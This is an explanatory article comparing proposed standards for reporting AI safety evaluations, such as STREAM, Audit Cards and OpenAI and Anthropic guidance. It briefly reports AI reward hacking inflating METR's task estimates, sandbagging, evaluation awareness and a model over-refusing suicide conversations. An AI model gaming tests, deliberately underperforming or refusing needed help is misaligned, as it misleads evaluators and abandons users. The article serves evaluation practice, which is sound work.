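# Reporting standards for AI safety evaluations: what a report should record about prompts, elicitation, grading and test conditions

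## What is in a safety evaluation report, and why is a score alone not enough?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to behave harmfully, or whether its safeguards hold when someone asks for help causing harm. Most of these models are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in and produce text and can now also use tools and carry out long tasks. Developers test their models before release, and government institutes and independent organisations also test some of them. The developer then publishes a model report, also called a "system card" or "model card", which is released with the model and describes the tests and their results.

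The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, covers, for example, ordinary abilities such as software engineering, as well as the model's safeguards, its honesty and its safety when it acts by itself with tools. It also assesses at length the model's sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear), its ability to sabotage work, and its evaluation awareness (recognizing that it is being tested). Many of these results are percentages, and what a percentage means depends on the kind of test.

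### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The maximal capability evaluation is the most demanding version in the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Testers look for the upper limit of a harmful ability before the developer adds protections, and they may use any means, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The developer learns from the result which protections the model will need.

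*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. On one philosophical definition that the paper cites, a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A test measures only performance, so a low score can come from an incapable model or from a capable one that the testers handled badly. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and a reader who knows nothing about how the testers did it cannot tell these two cases apart.

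Behaviour tests measure a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it is able to do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never tell one. Testers put the model in a range of situations and count how often it flatters, deceives or shows bias. The result is a rate for those situations, and other situations might give a different rate. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

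Safeguard tests check the protections a developer builds into or around a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests and adding classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic divides the safeguards chapter of one of its system cards into harmful requests, harmless requests, requests in an ambiguous context, and conversations over several turns, with further tests on user wellbeing. The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect mark on the harmful ones. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* recounts Anthropic's example of a model that declines every conversation about suicide, which could do well on a test that counts refusals but would leave a person in crisis without support.

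A good result on a safeguard test also depends on how hard the attackers tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems. The worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

Sources use all these terms differently. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy has no separate class for behaviour. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has classes for capabilities and propensities, and counts guardrail tests as capability tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and excludes tests of specific capabilities. So a claim that a model "did well on its safety evaluations" could mean quite different things, depending on who makes it.

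Safety evaluations also differ in method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers score in the same way for every model. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and look for flaws. An uplift study is a controlled trial with human subjects. One group gets the AI model, another gets only a web search, for example, and the researchers compare how far each group gets with a risky task.

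### From a prompt to a published number

Benchmarks are common in model reports, and they are the easiest kind of test to follow from start to finish. The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A developer wants to know whether its new model could give a person with little training laboratory advice that normally takes an expert. It asks the model 100 open-ended laboratory questions, uses an auto-grader to mark the answers, and treats a score of 65% or more as a cause for concern. The model scores 60%.

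Each of the 100 questions is an item. One might describe a cell culture that stopped growing two days after a change of medium, and ask for the likely causes and a way to check each. "Open-ended" means that the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, shows the difference by asking readers for the capital of Laos and then offering them London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. The two versions give different evidence about a person's knowledge of geography. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, mentions that OpenAI turned the multiple-choice benchmark ProtocolQA into open-ended questions for its o3 model, to make the test harder and more realistic.

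The item goes into a prompt, the full text that the model receives, which can also contain instructions, worked examples or advice on how to reason. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, delivers the prompt. For a plain question, it may only send the text and store the reply. For longer tasks, it gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act, look at the result and act again. The reply comes from one particular version of the model, with its refusals and filters switched on, off or partly on.

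Then somebody has to mark 100 pieces of free text. The grader can be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model, and "auto-grader" is the word for an AI model in this job. In the example it receives the question, the answer and a rubric, which lists what a correct answer must contain, and it returns a mark between 0 and 1. If the marks are s₁, s₂ and so on up to s₁₀₀, the score is their mean:

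(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀) / 100 = 0.60

The developer compares 0.60 with 0.65 and prints one line in the model report: laboratory questions, 60%, below the threshold of concern.

### What "60%" leaves open

A reader who has only that line cannot answer any of these questions:

- Who wrote the 100 questions, and from what source? Did the developer pick them out of a longer test, and if so, how?
- Had the model already met the questions or their answers in its training data (the usual word for this is contamination)?
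- What instructions and tools did the model have, and how many attempts at each question?
- How much effort did the testers put into getting the best out of it?
- Which version of the model answered, and did the developer release that version or another one?
- Were the safeguards on? If the model refused a question, did the refusal count as a wrong answer?
- Did the model show signs of recognising the test?
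- Which model did the marking, with what rubric, and how often would a human expert have given the same mark?
- Did 60 answers pass outright, or did most of the 100 earn partial credit?
- How far would the score move if the developer ran the whole test again?
- What would a trained biologist score on these questions, or a first-year student, or the developer's previous model?
- Why 65%? Did the developer choose that figure before it saw the result?

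In the example, the gap between the score and the threshold is five full marks. The model would have reached the level of concern if the auto-grader had passed five more of the answers it failed. Mundane details of a test can cause differences of that size. According to Ryan's account of the Anthropic guidance, results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, or on how the answer options are arranged.

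The question about the threshold also comes up with real reports. In one exercise in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams worked on scientific scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but still asked for clarity on "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Even an experienced reader with the full document could follow the scores but not tell which results would have changed the decision.

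### Good reporting, a good test and a safe model

Suppose that the developer in the example publishes answers to every question on the list. Its reporting is then good, but its test may still be bad. Readers might learn from the details that a fifth of the answer key is wrong, or that the questions come from a textbook and have little to do with experiments that fail. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, so long as it gives outside reviewers enough information to find that out. They warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. Conversely, if experts spend months on a careful test and the developer publishes only a percentage, outsiders cannot tell it from a careless one.

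Even a good test with full reporting does not settle whether a model is safe. Batalis points out that a model's success in spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. The two skills may overlap, but someone has to show that they do. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly finds that existing evaluations do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because the tests reveal only a limited amount. Arguably they miss the physical obstacles of laboratory work altogether, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight that objection deserves.

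The Singapore Consensus holds that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, so a reassuring result is limited evidence of safety. Some faults may appear only once people use a system in practice; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated information. Conversely, a high capability score does not by itself make a model unsafe to release, since strong safeguards or restricted access may contain the danger.

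How developers write up their tests matters even when the tests are this uncertain, because a reader cannot tell from a score how weak a test is. A thorough-looking report may lead readers to trust a poor test more than they should, which seems a reason to ask for details they can check.

### Who reads the reports, and what they decide

The developer's own staff use the results first. Anthropic uses safety evaluations to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs, and what the next round of safety training should address. For instance, based on its assessments, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. According to NPR, developers might make a model decline certain tasks for the general public if it turns out to be very capable at hacking or biology. If the model lies or does things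 nobody assigned to it, they might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and other outsiders need the evidence in these reports to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution, and to prepare for dangerous abilities before they arrive. They consider it especially important for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer often cannot undo such a release. Independent analysts use the reports to check a company's choices. Epoch AI had doubts about the tests but judged that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its AI Safety Level 3 precautions, a stricter tier of protection.

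A few outsiders see more than the public does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Such arrangements are still rare. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. Most readers have to rely on the model report, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

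### Older reporting checklists

Other fields met this problem earlier and responded with lists of what an author must report. In medicine, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) say that a report of a clinical trial should state, among other things, how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Machine learning followed much later. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and state what it is for and how well it performs under different conditions. Today's model reports descend from these, and "model card" is still one of the names for them. In the same year NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist. General standards of this kind require authors to describe their models, datasets, code and experimental procedures clearly,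 and McCaslin and colleagues call the checklist perhaps the most successful of them in machine learning.

These precedents only partly fit safety evaluations. A journal or conference can return a paper with an incomplete checklist, but a developer publishes its own model report, typically on a tight commercial schedule, without needing an editor's approval. Some of the missing details could also help someone build a weapon, which is rarely a concern with papers on image recognition.

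## Which reporting standards have been proposed, and how do they differ?

Since 2025, researchers, evaluators, a government department and two developers have published lists of what a report on an AI evaluation should contain. All the lists include the test's purpose, how it was run, which model was tested, and how certain the result is. They differ on other items, largely because their authors had different tests and testers in mind. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is the most detailed.

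### How STREAM works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: three on the threat that a test relates to, nine on how the testers built and graded it, three on elicitation, three on the model's performance, five on baselines and five on interpretation. No single test is subject to all 28. Three criteria apply only if people graded the test, three others apply only if an auto-grader did, and neither set applies to multiple-choice tests. Which baseline criteria apply depends on whether any people took the test. For example, 23 criteria apply to an auto-graded test with a human baseline.

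Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" level. For example, one criterion covers how long a company's safety team had to think about the results before release. The minimum requires the developer to make some statement about this, and full credit requires a rough figure, such as a number of days. A scorer awards 1 point if the report meets the minimum and has all or most of the details for full credit, 0.5 if it meets the minimum but lacks important details, and 0 if it falls short of the minimum. Full-credit details normally cannot make up for a gap in the minimum. Scorers grade each test separately, but they can grade the interpretation criteria once for all the tests.

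McCaslin and colleagues set no pass mark below a perfect score because they hold that a report gives outsiders enough information for scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. They included the half point to recognise developers who make an honest but incomplete effort.

Only information in the model report itself counts. If a benchmark's creators measured how well human experts do on it, but the developer leaves that figure out of its model report, the report fails the baseline criteria, even though anyone could look the figure up. The rule is meant to give readers the evidence in one place, so that they don't miss something important because it is in another document. It is strict, but it also means readers don't have to guess which of several published figures the developer relied on.

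The standard grew out of an older checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the co-authors. Three lead authors each extended it on their own, then merged their drafts and sent the result to 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. They had set themselves four goals before they began:

- A developer should not be able to comply superficially. The authors therefore replaced vague questions, such as how the developer made the test, with concrete ones, such as whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key.
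- Compliance should take little more work than a rigorous test already does. When the authors wrote their own sample answers, many needed only a few sentences, and they added a template to save time.
- Nobody should have to publish dangerous or proprietary details. A developer can give these to an independent party instead, and print that party's attestation.
- Different scorers should reach similar results. Five people tried out a late draft on two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording afterwards.

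Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues chose this field partly because experts seem to agree more about dangerous thresholds there than in many other fields. Reports on red-teaming and uplift studies need further details. For uplift studies, an appendix gives only provisional advice, such as that researchers should disclose how they chose the task and whether they consulted experts about it. McCaslin and colleagues expected to update the standard and thought extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares recent model reports with STREAM, still described version 1 as current in October 2025.

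### Threats and thresholds

For each test, the developer has to name the capability it measures and the threat model behind it: who might cause harm, by what route, and which abilities of the AI would help them. One sample answer in STREAM describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. If a lack of specialised laboratory technique holds such people back, a model that gives clear, expert advice on technique is a worry, and a test made up of troubleshooting questions makes sense. For full credit, the developer must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and mention any major limitations.

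The developer must then explain how much can be concluded from the score. If a model scores below a "rule-out" threshold, the developer is confident that it lacks the dangerous ability, and if it scores above a "rule-in" threshold, the developer is confident that it has the ability. Many tests can support only one of these thresholds. Another of STREAM's samples uses a multiple-choice test that is probably much easier than real laboratory work, and science undergraduates score 60% on it. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly could not give expert help, but one that scores above 60% may just be good at multiple-choice questions. The sample developer therefore treats a score above 60% as minor evidence of the ability and promises further testing.

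A report meets the minimum if it says whether a score on the test could be strong evidence either way. Full credit requires the actual score ranges, a reason for them, and whether the developer set them before or after running the test. One exemption looks a bit too generous, because a developer can earn full credit just by declaring that a test contributes little to its safety assessment. A developer could perhaps say this about every test with an awkward result. The interpretation criteria partly address this by requiring the developer to say which evidence its conclusion rests on.

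The developer should publish at least one question with a sample answer. It may redact anything dangerous, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, it should also say how typical the example is, because a developer could otherwise show its hardest question and make the whole test look harder than it was.

### What to compare the score with

A model's score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how others would score on the same test. Under STREAM, the preferred comparison is with people, usually experts. The developer has to report how many people took the test, what their qualifications were and, for full credit, how it recruited them. Calling them "experts" is too vague, because a chemist may know little about viruses. The developer also has to report their average score, with a measure of uncertainty for full credit, and any differences between their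 test and the model's. For example, people sometimes take a shortened version to save money, or answer only the questions in their own specialty.

The remaining criterion on human baselines concerns how hard the participants tried. At a minimum, a report must include how much time they had and which resources they could use, such as the internet. For full credit, it must also include how the developer motivated them and how long they actually spent on a typical question. McCaslin and colleagues point out that when participants make little effort, the baseline is too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is. Poor elicitation of the model causes the opposite error, making it look safer than it is.

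Developers who did not test any people must explain why. The standard gives two kinds of good reason. The comparison may not have been feasible, for example because of its cost or because export control law restricts who may see the questions, or it may not have been informative, for example because earlier models already far outperformed the experts. These developers then need another reference point. A panel of biosecurity experts might agree beforehand which scores would worry them. A developer whose model is not at the frontier can compare it with a stronger model that scored higher. This takes little effort, but the standard warns that if each developer shows only that its model is no more dangerous than the last one, models can become dangerous in absolute terms without any single report raising concern.

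### From results to a decision

The five interpretation criteria require the developer to state what it concluded about the model's capabilities and risk, and what it decided as a result, such as which safeguards to add. For full credit, it must also say how much each test contributed and describe any other important evidence.

The developer must also say what evidence would have changed its mind. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic this about its biological threshold, and it is probably the most useful question of the 28. The sample answer lists five conditions, any three of which would have put the model in a higher risk category, such as beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks or improving novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. For full credit, the developer also has to state whether it pre-registered these conditions, meaning that it announced them or shared them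 with a credible outsider before it had the results. It can still change its interpretation later if it acknowledges the change. Without this record, outsiders can't tell whether a company moved its threshold after seeing the score.

Models tend to improve after release, as users find better prompts and tools. Developers therefore have to predict how performance might rise over the next three to six months and, for open-weight models, also over the next 12 to 24 months. They also have to state how much time the safety team had to consider the results, because for some past releases it had only days or hours. They must report any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results. If there was none, they must say so explicitly to get points.

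### Scoring a passage

A short invented passage, in the style of a model report, shows how the scoring works in practice. It continues the example of the 100 laboratory questions:

> We gave the model 100 laboratory questions, because expert advice during lab work could help someone with little training grow a dangerous virus. The model scored 60%, below the 65% at which we would have added safeguards. Twelve microbiologists with doctorates scored 71% on average. They had eight hours and internet access, earned a bonus for high scores, and typically spent four minutes on a question. We conclude that the model cannot match an expert's advice and poses a low biological risk, and we released it with our standard protections. Our safety team had nine days to consider the results.

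On the 11 criteria for threat relevance, human baselines and interpretation, a scorer might grade it like this:

| Criterion | What the scorer finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat model | The actor, the virus and the ability; no reason why these questions are a good measure | 0.5 |
| Rule-in or rule-out threshold | A figure, but nothing on how strong the evidence is | 0 |
| Example question and answer | Nothing | 0 |
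| Who the human participants were | Number, field and degree; nothing on recruitment | 0.5 |
| Human scores | An average without any uncertainty | 0.5 |
| Human test conditions | Time, resources, bonus and time spent | 1 |
| Conclusions and evidence | A conclusion and a decision; nothing on other evidence | 0.5 |
| What would have changed the conclusion | A score of 65%; nothing on pre-registration | 0.5 |
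| Predictions | Nothing | 0 |
| Time before release | Nine days | 1 |
| Disagreements | Nothing | 0 |

The passage scores 4.5 points out of 11, though it reads quite well and contains more facts than the line "60%, below the threshold of concern". Some of the lost points would be easy to recover. For example, a sentence saying that nobody on the team disagreed would have earned half a point.

The sentence about 65% earns half a point for what would have changed the conclusion, but none for the threshold, because the developer never says whether 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Concrete criteria leave less room for judgment, but a lenient scorer might still decide that the sentence implies it is and give half a point there too.

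### Who ran the test, and on what terms

STREAM's criteria cover the qualifications and affiliations of graders but do not require anyone to state who paid for a test or who chose the testers. These questions matter most when an outside organisation does the testing. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus on them in *Audit Cards*. They define an audit as any formal evaluation process, including a developer's own. They derived three principles and six features from a review of 25 earlier works and interviews with 10 experts.

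The principles apply to everything in the report: testers should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations. The features are more specific:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record;
- what they evaluated and why, including what would make the result out of date, such as further fine-tuning of the model;
- how they did it, and how to interpret the scores;
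- what access and resources they had, for instance whether they could test the model without its safeguards, and how much time and computing power they used;
- how the developer selected them, who funded them and on what terms;
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

Of the 25 earlier works, 23 make the reporting of assumptions a central argument but only 12 mention access and resources at all, so *Audit Cards* is partly an attempt to draw attention to that neglected topic. Staufer and colleagues score each of the nine components 0 for no information, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for comprehensive reporting. The scores measure disclosure, so auditors who say that nobody reviewed their work, and explain why, get the full 2 for that component. The format's weakness is that it leaves the details each kind of test requires to other literature.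 This keeps it general, but a report could score well without a usable description of its prompts or grading.

AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a standard for outside evaluators. SecureBio, an organisation that tests the biological capabilities of AI models and helped to develop AEF-1, says it covers five areas: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom in the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Under its own commitments, SecureBio asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its public report if its access was too limited to judge something. It accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also indicates whether any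 redactions it makes materially affect its conclusions.

Much of this concerns conduct as well as reporting. That seems reasonable, since a statement that the testers were independent is of little use if they were not. But SecureBio's account covers the test itself in less detail than STREAM does. SecureBio promises to disclose which evaluations it ran and which scaffolds, tools and settings it used, but its account has no equivalent of STREAM's separate questions about graders, baselines and thresholds.

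### What the result is supposed to prove

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three types of claim and recommends a different harness and different evidence for each, because a test that supports one conclusion may be useless for another.

To support a claim about capability, such as that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, testers should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably have. They should report the harness, tools, budget and effort, and explain why the set-up is a credible proxy for the claimed ability. To show that one model outperforms another, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or a fixed set of standard ones. To show that safeguards hold, they should mount the strongest credible attack within the means of the relevant kind of adversary, and report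 which safeguards were active. The invented score of 60% could support a comparison with last year's model if both were tested with the same plain harness, but it would not show that 60% is the best the model can do.

OpenAI also wants testers to state how they checked for five things that can distort a score. In reward hacking, the model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Refusals can hide what the model can do. Contamination can raise the score, and broken problems, such as tasks with missing files or wrong answer keys, can lower it. In sandbagging, the model deliberately underperforms. Checking for these problems can change a result substantially. The evaluator METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting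 successes that came from reward hacking.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers contamination or the model's awareness of being tested, so a report could meet all of them without addressing either. OpenAI's list of what future standards should require includes evaluation awareness, along with the claim, the content of the tasks, the tested system, the budget and the elicitation methods. However, OpenAI says little about human baselines or the thresholds that trigger a decision, and its list omits payment and conflicts of interest. OpenAI is also advising the people who test its products, and it asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own agent software. This advice is likely to make the models look more capable rather than safer, so it is hard to see as self-serving, but readers may still prefer that someone else set the terms.

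OpenAI sets aside claims about misalignment and propensity in a footnote. Anthropic's recommendations of 13 November 2026 cover roughly those topics, with chapters on designing, running and reporting a safety evaluation. According to Ryan, they advise developers to check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document the configuration so that others can reproduce the result. Anthropic also wants tests to include longer conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. The recommendations are sensible but much less specific than STREAM's. A developer that tests its model for deception has general principles for writing up the results, but no detailed list of criteria made for that purpose.

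### General guidance and automatic records

Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED) takes a broader approach in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is meant for everyone who evaluates models, from developers to independent researchers. It recommends that they state, at minimum, the purpose of the evaluation and the contexts it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result including its statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. If a language model did the grading, evaluators should give its version and prompt. They should also report the dataset's languages and when it was made, because the right answers to some questions, such as who is prime minister of Canada, change over time.

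The post belongs to a series by members of the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an international group of government bodies. The EU AI Office's safety unit, the French institute INESIA and Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote the other posts. INESIA's covers the decision and the audience that an evaluation has to inform. ISED refers readers to Singapore's post for details on more complex systems. ISED also cites two documents on automated tests: the network's own best practices and AI 800-2, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. It says its proposals are consistent with both but also apply to tests that are not automated. ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more, such as one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but insists that the templates remain flexible.

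All these proposals depend on someone writing out the details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) doubt that this will happen on a large scale, because people have seldom adopted such forms in the past. They built software that collects results others have published and fills in as much of a standard record as it can. To decide what the record should include, they searched systematically for papers with recommendations on evaluation practice, kept 52 of 748 candidates, and extracted 730 separate recommendations. They also interviewed practitioners (10 interviews according to the abstract, 12 participants according to the main text).

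The resulting framework covers five stages of an evaluation: design, preparation, execution, maintenance, and publication. It includes contamination and test awareness, which STREAM lacks. The software has fields for only part of the framework. Reuel and colleagues left out decisions that published documents don't normally record, such as pilot runs, and would rather have evaluators record these through pre-registration.

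The software traces every score through up to five levels, from a family of related benchmarks down to the metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to one section of one version, MATH-500, as a particular website measured it. The software also flags missing settings needed to repeat the test, calculates what share of the fields have any content, shows whether the developer or someone else reported the result, and warns if scores from different sources are not comparable.

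This kind of scoring is fast and works for thousands of models, but it is shallower than STREAM's. A program can check whether the prompt template field is filled in, but STREAM, as McCaslin and colleagues set it up, needs a person to judge whether the developer gave a good reason for its threshold.

### Where the proposals conflict

The proposals disagree most clearly about checklists. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists burden evaluators, duplicate work and produce documents that nobody can compare, and they designed their own format so that an incomplete record is still useful. McCaslin and colleagues expect that a clear checklist might save developers time, and they consider anything short of full compliance insufficient. ISED wants disclosure in proportion to a system's risk and warns that rigid formats encourage gaming. The best approach depends on the purpose. Partial records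 are much better than none for a survey of thousands of ordinary benchmark results, but when a company decides whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a missing threshold or baseline may be exactly the information outsiders need.

The proposals also differ on where the information should appear. STREAM gives credit only for what is in the model report. Evaluation Cards assemble a record from several sources, and SecureBio prefers to publish its own report alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Under STREAM, a developer would get no credit for details that appear only in SecureBio's report. The developer could copy those details into its own report, but it would then choose which ones to include.

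Another conflict is over whether to publish test questions. STREAM requires an example from every test, but SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and reports only summary statistics, so that developers cannot optimise their models for particular tasks. ISED suggests synthetic examples for dangerous material. These might satisfy both, but an invented question is weaker evidence of what the real ones are like.

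The table compares what evaluators would report under each proposal. The entries for AEF-1 are based on SecureBio's account of its own practice, and those for Anthropic are based on Ryan's summary.

| Proposal | Who should report | Tests covered | Prompts | Elicitation | Test conditions | Grading | Can compliance be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Developers, with help from evaluators they hire | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Partly: number, format, one example; not contamination | Yes, in detail | Yes: version and safeguards; not test awareness | Yes, in detail | Yes: 0, 0.5 or 1 per criterion |
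| Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Developers and outside auditors | Any formal evaluation | In general terms | In general terms | Yes: access, safeguards, resources | In general terms | Yes: 0, 1 or 2 per component |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Nobody has to; software collects published results | Mainly benchmarks | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yes: automatic share of completed fields |
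| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Outside evaluators | Independent assessments | Names of the tests, and which are private | Scaffolds, tools and settings | Yes: model configurations and access | Little detail | No scoring method |
| Canadian guidance, by ISED | All evaluators | Any evaluation of language models and systems built on them | Yes, where safe | Partly: prompts and settings | Yes: version and settings | Yes, including an AI grader's prompt | No |
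| Third-party guidance, by OpenAI | Outside evaluators | Capability tests, safeguard tests, comparisons | Partly: task content and contamination | Yes, in detail | Yes, including safeguards and test awareness | Partly: scoring method and validity checks | No |
| Safety evaluation guidance, by Anthropic | Developers | Tests of propensity to cause or contribute to harm | Advice on design | Test configuration | Test configuration | Yes: check against experts, uncertainty | No |

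## What should a report say about where the test prompts came from?

Prompt provenance is the record of who or what wrote the test items, which source they came from, how the testers changed and selected them, and whether the model may have met them in training. For the invented test of 100 laboratory questions, a score of 60% on hard, new questions is a different result from 60% on questions the model has seen before. A full record has nine fields:

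| Field | What the report should state | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Who wrote the items, their qualifications and employer | Whether they knew the subject, and whether the developer wrote the test for its own model |
| Human or model authorship | Whether people or a model wrote the items; for a model, its name, version and instructions | Whether the tested model or a close relative wrote the test |
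| Source and version | The dataset and the exact release | Whether other published scores refer to the same test |
| Changes | Translations, rewording, corrections, a new answer format | Whether those scores are still comparable |
| Selection | The size of the original test and the rule for choosing a subset | Whether the choice made the test easier or harder |
| Filtering | Which items the testers removed, and why | Whether the filter helped to produce the result |
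| Answer format | Multiple choice, short answer, open-ended or a longer task | How much guessing or elimination could help |
| Public exposure | Where and when items or answers appeared, and any search for them in the training data | Whether memory could explain the score |
| Example item | One typical item with an answer | Whether the test resembles the threat |

For the laboratory questions, all this fits into a short paragraph and one example:

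> The test has 100 open-ended questions in English, and the model answered all of them. We took 30 at random from version 2 of a public benchmark of 400 multiple-choice questions and removed the answer options. Two microbiologists with doctorates wrote the other 70 for us this year, without using a language model, and we have not published them. We dropped 12 drafts that outside reviewers found ambiguous. The example below is of average difficulty.

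### What STREAM requires

STREAM covers about half of these fields. The developer must state how many different questions the model answered. If those questions come from a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original test and an explanation of how the developer chose the subset. For tasks where a model acts over many steps, the developer should give the number of subtasks or another indication of size. McCaslin and colleagues point out that picking unusually difficult items sets a very high bar for the model, but narrowing a broad test to the ability of concern can make it more relevant.

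A report can give the basic facts about its test prompts in a few words. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy, as four thousand fact-seeking questions with short answers, which covers both the number and the format. It describes PersonQA as questions and publicly available facts about people, but doesn't give the number of questions.

To meet STREAM's minimum for answer format, a report must describe what the model had to produce, such as a choice from five options, a reply of one or two sentences, or a complete experimental protocol. If a test mixes formats, the developer must give the proportions. If someone else designed the test, full credit also requires the developer to acknowledge and justify any change to the recommended method. Multiple-choice questions aren't necessarily easier than open-ended ones. Some test designers have found that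 they can be harder when the number of correct options is unspecified, because in an open-ended answer a model can make up for gaps in its knowledge by writing well.

STREAM includes a sample of a redacted test question. The sample blacks out the sensitive passages but gives their approximate length, the list of things an answer must include, and the question's difficulty, which is at the 54th percentile of the test.

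The standard is weaker on who wrote the questions. McCaslin and colleagues mention the question-writers' experience as the kind of concrete detail a standard should cover, but their final criterion is about the people who wrote the answer key or grading rubric. The same people often write both, but a company might buy questions from one contractor and answers from another. None of the 28 criteria covers whether a model wrote the questions.

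### Selected and altered items

Filtering the test questions can determine part of a result in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a score of about 87% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The designers kept only questions that both of their experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Non-experts therefore score badly on it by construction, and a reader who didn't know about the filter might overestimate how far the model outperforms an ordinary person.

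FutureHouse built ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice benchmark, and OpenAI made an open-ended version of it for its o3 report. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can make a test more valuable, but they cite this one as an example of developers modifying a published benchmark significantly without clearly explaining the changes. To compare OpenAI's score with anyone else's, a reader would need to know whether OpenAI converted every question, which ones it reworded, and how it graded the free-text answers.

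Rewording is easy to get wrong. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, removed the options from 50 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions and later found that three still had wording that only made sense with the options. Models scored 8.8 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version across all 50 questions, but only 6.0 points higher when those three were excluded.

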